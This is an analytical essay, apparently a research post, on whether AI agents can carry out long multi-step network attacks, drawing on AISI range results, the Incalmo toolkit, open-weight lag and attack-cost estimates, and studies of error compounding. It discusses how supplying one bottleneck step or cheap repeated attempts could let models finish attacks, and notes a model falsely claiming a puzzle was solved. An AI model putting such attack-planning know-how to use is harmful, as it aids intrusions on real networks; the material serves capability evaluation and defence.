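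Most of these errors matter less than they first appear to in judging whether the gap is temporary. If horizons double every 4.7 months, an estimate that is double the true horizon makes the forecast date for a given task 4.7 months too early, and one that is ten times the true horizon makes it about 16 months too early. The gap would last only if the trend slowed or did not hold for some kind of task.

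### From puzzles to whole attacks

Network attacks might be this kind of task. AISI has too few ranges to estimate horizons from them, so its doubling times are based only on puzzles. Even a puzzle that takes an expert ten hours usually involves only one system. An attacker inside a company network has to find the machines on it, decide which are worth attacking, and keep track of every password and foothold.

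AISI's results show that puzzle scores can badly overpredict performance on a chain. Suppose GPT-5.5's true success rate on ten-hour puzzles was 95%, a cautious figure for a model that almost never failed on them. At a constant failure rate per hour, it would finish a 20-hour task 90% of the time. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones, a chain that takes an expert about 20 hours, in three of ten attempts, with a budget up to 40 times as large. At a constant failure rate, that result corresponds to a 50% horizon of less than 12 hours. Either the chain is harder per hour than the puzzles, or it becomes harder as it goes on.

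The progress that raised puzzle scores has also raised completion rates on the ranges. A newer version of Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, and the first version did so in three of ten. Luck could account for that difference, but the newer version also finished a second range that no model had finished before. These results support a weaker form of the view that the gap is temporary, in which models master chains of steps some months after they master puzzles of similar length.

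Real networks may add a further delay. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) argues that existing hacking benchmarks, including capture-the-flag suites, leave out much of what makes working company systems difficult. Some evidence from outside hacking shows how large the difference between benchmarks and everyday work can be. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used OpenAI and Google data on the tasks their own staff give to models. The 80% horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart gave figures 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

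If the pace were the same in both settings, a 33-fold difference would equal five doublings, or about two years at AISI's rate. Naam argues that the pace differs. OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied, so the difference was widening. This is the most direct challenge to the view that the gap is temporary, because it concerns the growth rate and not just the starting point. But it rests on a few months of data and on tasks that the companies' staff chose for their own purposes. Some of those tasks may have been impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses.

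How far the finding applies to hacking depends on why everyday work is harder. METR's November tests included open-ended tasks with no automatic check, such as designing an evaluation that METR could use in its own research. Faisal reports that METR's staff judged none of the models' designs good enough to use, though Claude Opus 5.5 came close to the standard and every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. Much of a network attack is easier to check. For example, a model can test a stolen password by trying it. Choosing which of a hundred leads to pursue is closer to the judgement METR tested, and a model may get feedback on a bad choice only after many hours.

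### How soon open-weight models catch up

If the gap is temporary for the leading models, it closes months later for open-weight models, which anyone can download and strip of safeguards. In July 2026 AISI compared two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models and estimated a lag of four to seven months. It had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models from January to September 2025. The Lyptus study put the lag at 5.7 months.

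The lag was longer for chains than for single skills. On AISI's self-contained tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, at all four levels of difficulty. On The Last Ones, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro showed a larger difference. It matched Opus 4.5, released five months earlier, on the self-contained tasks, but on The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older than V4-Pro and had not been at the frontier even when it was released. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has few ranges, but they fit the pattern in the leading models, which also did better on puzzles than on completing whole chains.

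If horizons double every 4.7 months, an open-weight model four to seven months behind the leading model has about a third to a half of the leader's horizon. If each model's failure rate stays constant through a chain that the leader finishes half the time, the open-weight model would finish it roughly 14% to 29% of the time. An attacker who can tolerate repeated failures could still use such a model. With the same lag, open-weight equivalents of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, would have been due between August and November. AISI cautioned that its comparison does not predict whether open-weight developers will reproduce jumps as large as those.

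The open-weight models' lower cost partly makes up for their lower reliability. A full 100-million-token run on a range cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 for either Claude model. The open-weight models were also cheaper on self-contained tasks that both models in a pair always solved. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI used other suppliers for the open-weight models, so actual costs may differ.

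For the price of one range run with Opus, someone could make about 70 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If the cheaper model finished one attempt in a hundred, a completed attack would cost $119 on average. But low prices help only if the model sometimes finishes. GLM-5.2 reached the seventh step of The Last Ones with slightly fewer tokens than any other model AISI tested, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to the eleventh, and then stalled. If it stalled because it lacked a skill, more attempts at the same price would have stalled at the same step.

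## The view that a few hard steps, not length, stop models

A model would probably stall as GLM-5.2 did if it lacked the skill for one bottleneck step in a chain that was otherwise routine for it.

Two invented chains of 32 steps show how this differs from failure through length. In the even chain, a model passes every step 90% of the time. In the bottleneck chain, it passes 31 steps 99% of the time and the remaining step only 5% of the time. It finishes the even chain in 3.4% of attempts (0.9^32) and the bottleneck chain in 3.7% (0.99^31 × 0.05). The completion rates are almost the same, but the remedies are not:

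| Change | Even chain | Bottleneck chain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| Remove 16 ordinary steps, or halve the failure rate on all of them | 19% | 4% |
| Have someone else do one step (the hard one, if there is one) | 3.8% | 73% |

Whether a larger budget helps with the bottleneck depends on what the 5% means. If every try at the hard step has a separate 5% chance, ten tries per attempt would get the model past it 40% of the time and raise the completion rate to about 29%. But the model might instead be able to do the step on only one network in twenty, in which case extra tries would not raise the completion rate.

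Some evidence from outside hacking suggests that the number of steps is a poor guide to a task's difficulty. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) compares agents across several kinds of task and notes that agents controlling a body can fail abruptly after a few actions, while web-browsing agents can stay reliable over a similar number.

### Where attempts stop

If the hard step in the bottleneck chain is the 20th, 78% of attempts end there. In the even chain, just over half of attempts have ended by step 7, and only about one in 74 ends at step 20. Ten attempts are usually enough to tell these patterns apart, but the evaluator needs to compare each step's success rate instead of counting failures. Otherwise the early steps will look hard simply because more attempts reach them.

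Knowing where a model got stuck can also correct a wrong guess about which skill it lacks. Claude Mythos Preview at first failed to complete Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on an industrial site. AISI found that the model had got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so the failure was not evidence that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

An attempt may stop some time after the mistake that caused it to fail. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, read 95 failed runs by systems of several AI agents working together. The median error occurred 18% of the way into the run. In 37 of the 88 runs from one collection, the error came before the step that human labellers had marked as decisive. If every attempt stalls at step 20, step 20 may be hard, or it may be the first step that depends on something the model tends to get wrong at step 4.

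Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs of software, computer-use and science tasks. Invalid actions were the most common mistakes, but most followed from an earlier error, and the errors that started a failure were usually in reasoning or planning. An evaluator who looks only at the last failed command will therefore blame a lack of technical skill too often. Models can't yet reliably find the first mistake either. The best of six leading models identified it in 27% of the software runs and 32% of the computer-use runs.

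Broad labels for failures help even less. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) labels 42% to 49% of the failures of three web-browsing agents "get stuck midway" and attributes them to weak planning. But a model that lacked one skill needed halfway through each task would get the same label.

### Why good puzzle scores can hide a missing skill

A multi-step attack can fail at its weakest step, and an average score on a suite of capture-the-flag tasks can hide that weakness. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind study, used records of past breaches and experts' cost estimates to find the stages of an attack that give attackers the most trouble. The study then tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished challenges aimed at those stages, and the model solved 11. Its success rate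 by type of skill was 40% for avoiding detection and attribution, 30% for writing malware, 11% for gathering information and 6% for exploiting vulnerabilities.

If a chain needed one challenge of each type, and the results were independent, the model would finish about once in 1,200 attempts. If it had the same average success rate but was equally good at all four types, it would finish about once in 440. For any given average, uneven skills always make the chain harder to complete. The results also show that a bottleneck for people isn't necessarily one for a model. Gemini did best at a kind of work the researchers had included because human attackers find it costly.

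Newer models are much stronger but still uneven. On Irregular's single-skill challenges, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% in simulated network attacks, 100% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and 52% in evasion. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94%, 85% and 51%. Evasion hardly improved. This weakness doesn't affect results on a cyber range without defenders, but it could determine whether an attack succeeds on a monitored network.

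A test suite may also leave out a skill altogether. Rodriguez and colleagues found that evaluations often neglected evasion and persistence (keeping access to a machine after breaking into it). The next step in an attack chain may depend on continued access, but a puzzle that ends when the player finds the flag gives no reason to maintain it.

Puzzles also contain hints that a real target does not. The player knows that a weakness exists and usually which program or website contains it. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* that designers build these challenges to be solvable by a single route, while a real system may have no exploitable weakness at all. An intruder therefore has to decide when to give up and look elsewhere, whereas a player can reasonably keep trying.

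AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, removes much of this help. Its company network went through a security design review, and AISI deliberately planted no route through it. With safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run, despite its high scores on two of Irregular's three skills. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra finished all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra finished 11 before an infrastructure problem halted the last, so the newest models evidently don't need the hints. But on the single-skill tests, GPT-6 Astra led GPT-5.6 Sol by 6 points in one skill and 15 in another, which gave little reason to expect that it would finish every uninterrupted run of a chain that GPT-5.6 Sol never completed.

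The remaining difficulty is choosing among routes. Suppose an attack has five stages with four plausible options at each, only one of which works. A model that learns after each stage whether its choice worked needs at most 20 tries. If it learns only at the end, it may need up to 1,024. A puzzle that tests one stage doesn't measure this difficulty. AISI describes a real case in which a frontier model found a five-step route through a misconfigured system that would have let an ordinary user reach other users' data. AISI's engineers could follow the route but found it unintuitive, and thought a routine review would probably have missed it. The route was short, and the hard part was finding it, which cost less than £150 in tokens.

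### What happened when software did the hard steps

The most direct way to test for a bottleneck is to supply the step a model seems unable to do. In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025), from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, did this in 40 simulated networks they built, each with 22 to 50 machines. The goal was to steal data in ten of the networks and to gain full control of important machines in the other thirty.

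They then built Incalmo, a toolkit that separates planning from execution. The model chooses among five high-level tasks, such as scanning a network or moving to another machine, and conventional software carries them out. Other software records what the attack has revealed and works out which routes are open, so the model can look this up instead of searching a long history.

Claude Sonnet 4 had five trials of up to 75 minutes on each of 40 networks. It captured at least one target on 37 networks with Incalmo and on three with the best of the existing methods, in which the model writes its own commands. It captured at least one target in all five trials on 28 networks with Incalmo and on none without it. Capturing one target is a looser standard than finishing the whole chain, however. Even with Incalmo, the model captured every target on only nine networks, counting all five trials together.

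Singer and colleagues also read the logs to see how models failed without the toolkit. The models had trouble both choosing tasks and carrying them out. Depending on the model and network, 47% to 90% of the tasks the models attempted were irrelevant to a successful attack. Of the relevant tasks, they carried out 6% to 41% incorrectly.

Removing parts of the toolkit helps to separate these problems. The researchers ran these tests on ten of the networks, with a range of models:

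| Version of the toolkit | Networks with at least one target captured, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Complete | 6 to 9, depending on the model |
| Model cannot consult the records or the list of open routes | 1 to 5 fewer |
| 19 ready-made low-level actions in place of the five high-level tasks | 0 for all ten models |

A simple bottleneck does not easily explain the last row. The models were given ready-made low-level actions, so they no longer had to write difficult commands correctly, and they could still consult the records. Yet they failed everywhere, apparently because they now had to choose and order many small actions. The five high-level tasks had supplied technical skill and also shortened the long chain of decisions.

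In a test on three networks, Singer and colleagues replaced the conventional software with agents running on Claude Sonnet 3.5. The attack failed on every network when these agents handled all five kinds of task, but it could succeed when they handled only one kind and software did the rest. The researchers thought the agents showed promise at every kind except searching a captured machine for useful information. Difficulty with that step may have stopped the full attacks, or the errors of five imperfect agents may have multiplied, as the length view predicts.

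The three networks on which models using Incalmo failed fit the bottleneck view better. All three required scans from both outside and inside the network. The models did not seem to account for the fact that a scan from a different place could give a different result, and that alone was enough to prevent success on each.

These results show that outside help can be enough on simulated networks, but they do not show that Incalmo would work on real ones. Anthropic noted that the researchers had built some of the tools with these scenarios in mind, that the attacks relied on known vulnerabilities, and that nobody defended the networks.

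Later models needed this toolkit less. Schneier (2026), in *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities*, quoted Anthropic's report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could succeed on a minority of the networks with standard tools alone. It succeeded this way in two of five trials on a simulation of the 2017 data breach at the credit agency Equifax. Sonnet 3.5 had taken data from all 48 databases on that network with the toolkit, but had given up before discovering any targets without it. Anthropic concluded that the older model already had the strategic reasoning but lacked technical knowledge and the ability to solve problems by itself. Sonnet 4.5 still made no meaningful progress without the toolkit on five of the nine networks tested.

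### Choosing and remembering are skills too

Defenders of the length view can reply that deciding what to do next, doing things in the right order and remembering earlier discoveries are also skills, and that models need them for long tasks.

Deng and colleagues examined 200 failed runs by five AI hacking systems to measure how many of the failures were of this kind. When an agent described the right approach but issued faulty commands, they classed the failure as a capability gap. When it had used the necessary tools successfully but still failed, they classed it as a complexity barrier. Capability gaps accounted for 42% of failures and complexity barriers for 58%. Agents forgot passwords they had found, committed too early to one route, gathered information without acting on it, or completed separate stages but failed to connect them.

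Better tools fixed a smaller share of failures on longer tasks, where the agents' weaknesses in planning and memory mattered most. On web challenges of one to three steps, better tools resolved 68% of failures. On a simulated company network that required five to ten steps across several machines, 79% of failures persisted regardless of the tools.

"Planning" may be too broad a name for the problem. *OdysseyArena* (2026) examined 47 failures by Gemini 3 Pro in long interactive tasks. Of these, 38 involved poor exploration, usually settling too soon on a mediocre strategy, and 27 involved failing to use information the model had already gathered. Only two involved failing to form a high-level plan. An ability needed throughout a task can also be a bottleneck, just as a single step can. *From Capabilities to Performance* (2025) found that hacking agents that could not monitor a network as it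 changed failed every task that depended on this.

Whether length or a hard step stopped a model depends partly on how the two are defined. Suppose a model that finds a password at step 2 remembers it 95% of the time if the password is needed at step 5, but only 5% of the time if it is needed at step 25. An evaluator looking at the long chain would find a bottleneck at step 25. The same step is easy in a short chain, so length caused the bottleneck. Giving the model the password at step 25 would remove the bottleneck, and so would a better system for keeping notes.

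Deng and colleagues built a system that stores discoveries outside the model's working text and estimates how promising each route is. Adding the difficulty estimates cut the rate of complexity failures from 58% to 27% but did not change the rate of capability gaps. The full system took control of four of the five machines on the company network, compared with at most two for earlier systems. They argued that more capable models alone would not remove the problem. That now looks too pessimistic, because within two months Claude Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones, a much longer chain.

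### What one supplied step can open

If a bottleneck stops a model, a person or tool that supplies that one step can let it complete the whole chain. Help with one step raises the completion rate from 3.7% to 73% in the bottleneck chain, but only from 3.4% to 3.8% in the even chain. The helper doesn't have to be able to carry out the rest of the attack. Human operators have supplied steps in real campaigns, and software can supply a step repeatedly for people who don't understand it.

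The choice of model may matter little once software like Incalmo exists. Smaller models using the toolkit captured a target on nine of ten networks, while larger models without it did so on two. A risk estimate based on unaided models would have missed this capability. No run cost more than about $15 in model use, and Singer and colleagues published the code so that defenders could use it too.

Defenders can use the same arithmetic. A model that passes each of 32 steps 99% of the time completes the whole task 72% of the time. Making one step so hard that the model passes it only 5% of the time cuts the completion rate to 3.7%. Rodriguez and colleagues look for bottlenecks partly to find where a defence would disrupt an attack most.

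Supplying one hard step also helps an attacker less if there is another bottleneck later in the task. If a model has a 5% chance of completing each of two steps and a 99% chance of completing each of 30 others, it finishes about 0.2% of attempts. Supplying one of the hard steps raises this to only 3.7%, while supplying both raises it to 74%. When every attempt ends at the first bottleneck, the evaluator learns nothing about the second. To find it, the evaluator has to give the model the result of the step it failed and let it continue.

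## Whether errors build up or get repaired

The length view and the view that the gap is temporary use the same algebra but disagree about mistakes. If a model's mistakes stay in its work and make further mistakes more likely, models will be unable to complete long chains of steps for a long time. If the model notices and repairs its mistakes, a long chain is only somewhat harder than a short one. Hacking tests can't easily settle this, because longer attacks usually contain harder steps too. Some researchers have therefore studied harmless tasks, where they can add steps without making any single step much harder.

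### Adding up numbers

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary that pairs five-letter English words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model receives one or more of the words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. The dictionary supplies the necessary knowledge and the words supply the plan, so the task tests only execution, meaning the ability to carry out steps already chosen for the model.

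The experiment has two main scores. The first is the chance that the model has made no mistake so far. The second is the chance that it updates its previous total correctly at a given turn, even if that total was already wrong. The second score shows whether the model is getting worse at updating the total, since it doesn't penalise the model for earlier errors.

Sinha and colleagues first tested two families of open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3 (4 to 32 billion parameters) and Google's Gemma3 (4 to 27 billion). The models received one word per turn and had to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through turn 15 without a mistake. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69. Larger models lasted much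 longer than smaller ones that had done equally well on the first turn.

The second score also fell, which means models became less accurate at individual turns as the run went on. A small constant risk of error at each turn therefore could not explain all of the failures.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Models might get worse at later turns because the text they have to read keeps growing, or because it contains more and more of their own errors. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Any drop from turn 1 with an error-free record can be attributed to the length of the text, and any further drop with an equally long record that contains errors can be attributed to the errors.

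Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at turn 1 even when all the earlier answers in the model's history were correct, and it fell further as the share of planted errors in that history rose. Sinha and colleagues call the second effect self-conditioning, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make mistakes after seeing its own earlier ones.

Size helped with only one of the two problems. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfect at turn 100 when their record contained no errors, but they still got worse as the number of planted errors increased. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this follows from training, which teaches a model to produce the most likely continuation of a text. The most likely continuation of a long list of wrong totals may be another wrong total. The same skill lets a model pick up a task from a few examples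 in its prompt. Larger models are better at this, so there is no reason to expect size alone to prevent self-conditioning.

Reasoning before answering did stop earlier errors from leading to more, at least in the Qwen3 models tested this way. With their reasoning mode on, accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Developers train such models by rewarding correct results, which may weaken the tendency to continue a pattern. The software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approaches each turn afresh. Telling an ordinary model to write out its working did not solve the problem.

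Other remedies had mixed results. Showing a model only its most recent turns kept it accurate for longer, which fits the idea that earlier errors cause later ones. This works in a running-total task because the latest total contains everything the model needs. An intruder who needs a password found 200 commands ago can't discard earlier text as safely. Sinha and colleagues also told models to recheck their previous total at every turn. Gemma3 improved at first but then filled its context window, while the Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made new errors during the check.

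Self-conditioning, where one mistake makes later ones more likely, doesn't change the p^n model's predictions, because in that model the first mistake ends the attempt. It matters when an AI can still recover from a mistake, because it makes further mistakes more likely during the recovery. It is therefore mainly a problem for the view that the gap is temporary, which relies on repair. The finding that reasoning removes self-conditioning supports that view.

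Something similar may happen in more realistic work. Sinha and colleagues read through another team's labelled collection of failed agent runs and found that agents kept repeating an earlier mistake in roughly 20% of the failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household chores described in text). The figures are rough, since an agent may also repeat itself because it fails to generate an alternative.

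### How long a reasoning model can keep going

In a further experiment, Sinha and colleagues gave each model all the words at once and searched for the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even very large models could add up no more than about six words. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four, while R1, the reasoning model built on it, handled over 100. The last column below shows the constant failure rate per step that would produce each result.

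| Model | Longest list at 80% accuracy | Implied failure rate per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

All four models would score at least 99.8% on a test of single steps, but GPT-5 could handle a list 18 times as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro could. Scores on short tasks hide such differences, which is the "illusion" in the paper's title.

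The failure rates in the table don't include errors that a model corrected while reasoning, because only the final total is scored. Sinha and colleagues point out that a model could in principle add a list of numbers in parallel instead of one after another. They repeated the test with chains of small matrix multiplications, which are harder to do in parallel, and found the same pattern. Models without written reasoning couldn't multiply even two matrices.

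GPT-5, the strongest model in the study, was released in August 2025. Sinha and colleagues say that good performance on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work, where an agent has to choose among many possible actions.

### Puzzles with no reply until the end

A few months earlier, a team at Apple had drawn a much more pessimistic conclusion from a similar pattern. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, on four puzzles of increasing size. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves.

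Shojaee and colleagues found that ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on small puzzles, while reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain puzzle size, the accuracy of both fell to almost zero. Close to that point, the reasoning models also began to write less, although they had plenty of their 64,000 tokens left. In failed attempts, they often settled on an early wrong answer and used their remaining tokens on it. Giving the models the algorithm for solving the puzzle did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models do not develop problem-solving abilities that generalise.

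The sudden collapse is weaker evidence than it looks, at least for the Tower of Hanoi, because a constant and fairly low error rate per move can also produce a sudden drop when results are plotted by number of disks. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A model with a constant 99.5% chance of getting each move right would solve 86% of five-disk puzzles (31 moves), 28% of eight-disk puzzles (255 moves) and under 1% of ten-disk puzzles (1,023 moves).

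Sinha and colleagues make the related objection that the models followed the correct plan for many moves before going wrong, so they evidently had the plan but failed to carry it out. That would also explain why giving them the algorithm made no difference.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply that Anthropic's Claude Opus largely wrote, argues that some puzzles had no solution, that the models ran into output limits, and that the length of a solution is a poor guide to how hard it is to find. In the Tower of Hanoi tests in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), however, no model's answer reached the 30,000-token limit, so output limits were not the main cause of failure there. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) revisited two of the four puzzles, and later researchers cite it as evidence that performance depends heavily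 on how the test presents the task.

*BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example of such a failure. Qwen3-4B, answering without extended reasoning, had to write out the 127 moves that solve the Tower of Hanoi with seven disks. It made 22 correct moves, then tried to put disk 5 on top of a smaller disk. It wrote 40 more moves that no longer made sense, stopped at move 63 and ended its answer by stating that all the disks had arrived. A real set of pegs, or a program that rejects illegal moves, would have exposed the mistake at move 23.

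Arithmetic tests show more precisely how accuracy falls over longer tasks when models get no feedback. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models, without a calculator or other tools, on procedures of 5 to 95 simple calculations, each using earlier results. Average accuracy fell from 63% at 5 steps to 20% at 95.

This is a large drop, but far smaller than a constant error rate would predict. A model that gets through five steps 63% of the time would, at the same error rate per step, get through 95 steps about once in 6,500 attempts. The average combines models that performed very differently. Two of the 15 were close to zero at every length, while others did well on short procedures and lost more than 55 percentage points as the procedures got longer. Averaging strong and weak models together flattens the curve, just as mixing easy and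 hard tasks does in METR's data.

Panda and colleagues also checked the written steps of the ten models that usually showed their working. On average, these models completed 89% of a 5-step procedure before their first error, and 28% of a 95-step one. If every step had a 96.5% chance of success, the figures would be 90% and 28%. These results fit a constant error rate about as closely as those of any of these experiments, though averaging over ten models could hide error rates that rise or fall within each model.

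Several things besides length lowered the scores. The longer procedures produced some very large numbers, and when every value stayed below 100, accuracy fell only from 60% to 34%. Letting each step use results from up to seven steps back, instead of only the previous one, lowered accuracy by about 24 percentage points. At 95 steps, 43% of the wrong answers were missing answers. Arithmetic mistakes were the most common first error at every length, but the share of first errors that came from using the wrong value or skipping a step rose from 23% to 36%.

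Models almost never corrected a wrong answer once they had given it. Giving credit for a correct answer later in the same output would have raised accuracy by about 0.03 percentage points. The largest models in the study were DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, and Panda and colleagues tested no commercial frontier models. They do not claim that the results apply to agents with tools, and an agent that could run code would presumably use a program for the arithmetic.

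### Agents that can see what happened

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* introduces HORIZON, a benchmark that covers tasks with and without feedback. It lengthens short tasks by inserting steps that the agent cannot skip or by joining several tasks together. The tasks involve websites, the command line, databases and a simulated two-armed robot. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in 36% of their 3,132 runs.

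In the robot tasks, the model wrote a complete plan before the simulator carried any of it out, so it got no feedback. GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 93% on the shortest tasks to 41%, 26% and then 7% as the tasks got longer, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 96% to 26%, 11% and 4%. If longer tasks were only as hard as doing several short ones in a row, GPT-5-mini would have completed even five of them 68% of the time. Joining tasks evidently created new ways to fail. In one example, the plan has the robot grasp a second cube while its gripper still holds the first, a mistake that can't happen with only one cube.

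On the other tasks, success held up fairly well over the first few extensions and then dropped sharply. Under p^n the largest losses come at the start, so this pattern does not fit a constant success rate per step either. It looks more like agents reaching some limit. For GPT-5-mini, 25% of the command-line failures happened because it lost track of information that no longer fitted in its memory. One of the printed web runs ended when the agent reached a cap of 60 actions. Task selection also exaggerates the early losses, because for the web and command-line tests the team kept only short tasks that GPT-5-mini had solved in a trial run, some of them perhaps by luck.

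A language model sorted the 1,995 failures in HORIZON into seven types. Planning errors were the most common, making up 65% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 47% of Claude Sonnet 4's. "History error accumulation", in which small mistakes grow as later steps build on them, accounted for only 0.1% of command-line failures and none elsewhere.

That figure mostly reflects how the failures were labelled, so it doesn't refute the idea that errors build up. According to the benchmark website for *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, the judging model had to assign each failure one main type and name the step where it first occurred. A bad plan at step 3 that ruins the next 40 steps therefore counts as a planning error. Rahman and colleagues looked for the first error behind each failure and traced most invalid actions to an earlier mistake. People also checked only 40 of HORIZON's 1,995 labels, according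 to *LongRCA Bench* (2026), which compares collections of this kind.

The HORIZON team concludes that larger models alone are unlikely to solve these problems. The evidence for this is thin because it comes from only two models, neither of which was the strongest available even in 2025. In April 2026 they were still the only two the leaderboard listed as tested in all four areas. One of the paper's charts labels the same results as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so there is some doubt about which models produced them.

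Feedback is less useful when an agent has to work out what it means. In *UltraHorizon*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) put agents in small artificial worlds with hidden rules. In one, the agent walks around a grid of letters and has to infer what each letter does from changes in its score and energy. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GLM-4.5, DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-235B, and people did better than all five.

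Luo and colleagues tested whether length or difficulty caused the failures by varying the number of hidden rules for GLM-4.5 and putting no limit on its exploration. The agent earned 34% of the available points with one rule, 14% with two and under 6% with five. They took this as a sign that length was the main obstacle.

But the lower scores on tasks with more rules may have another cause. The score is the share of available points the agent earned, and tasks with more rules have more points. Measured in rules, the agent earned credit for about 0.34 of a rule when there was one to find and 0.28 when there were two, three, four or five, so it discovered about the same amount each time. It also missed two-thirds of the credit when there was only one rule, so the individual steps were not easy for it. An agent that gives up early, or sticks with its first idea, would produce the same figures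 without any errors building up.

Luo and colleagues do report signs of the second problem. Agents often fixed on an early assumption and then explored only a narrow range of actions. Giving GLM-4.5 more steps helped little. In the grid world, its score peaked at 7.3 out of 100 with 125 steps and fell to 6.6 with 150, and in a simulated genetics laboratory it did best with the lowest step limit. It made better use of long runs when the software cleared the conversation near the memory limit and prompted the agent to reread its own notes. This resembles the short memory that helped in the adding task, except that notes preserve what the agent will need later. AISI's finding that its newest models gain the most from larger token budgets suggests that agents have since become better at using extra steps.

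### A million moves without a mistake

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) provide the strongest evidence against a fixed limit on task length. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, they used a fairly small model without extended reasoning to complete the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which needs 1,048,575 moves, with no errors. They did not try to make the model itself more reliable.

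Their system gives every move to a separate call to the model. Each call receives only the information needed for that one move, so no call ever reads a long history or sees an earlier mistake. The system then asks for the same move several times and accepts an answer once it is k votes ahead of every other answer. If the model gives the right answer with probability p, and all its wrong answers agree with one another (the worst case), the chance of accepting the right one is

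1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p at 99%, the results over the full puzzle are:

| Lead required (k) | Wrong moves accepted | Chance of a perfect run of 1,048,575 moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Each vote added to the required lead makes a wrong move 99 times rarer and adds about one call per move, so errors fall exponentially as calls increase linearly. A lead of six would be enough for a billion moves. LeCun argued that a language model's error rate can never reach zero. That is true here, but a larger lead can still bring the chance of finishing as close to 100% as needed.

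Each vote has to cover a small step. A model that is right 99% of the time per move would write a block of 1,000 correct moves about once in 23,000 attempts, so voting on whole blocks would hardly ever turn up two correct ones. Voting also requires the right answer to be more likely than any particular wrong one. If the model is right 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 60%, choosing the first answer to lead by four votes gives the right one only 16% of the time, compared with 40% from asking once. The errors also have to be reasonably independent. Meyerson and colleagues therefore discard badly formatted answers, which often indicate confused reasoning that several votes might share.

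Voting is therefore safe only where steps can be checked. It compares the model's answers with one another, so it can't catch a mistake that most of them share. Someone has to test sample steps against known answers beforehand to establish that the model is usually right, and the software has to recognise when two answers are the same. Both are easy in the Tower of Hanoi, where a simple rule gives the correct next move. They are much harder when the model must judge something like which machine to attack next, because several answers may be good and the feedback comes late.

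Sinha and colleagues saw only marginal gains when they tried voting with a Gemma3 model on the adding task. Shared errors probably explain this too, since all the votes came from a model reading the same history, including the same past mistakes, whereas each of Meyerson's calls started afresh.

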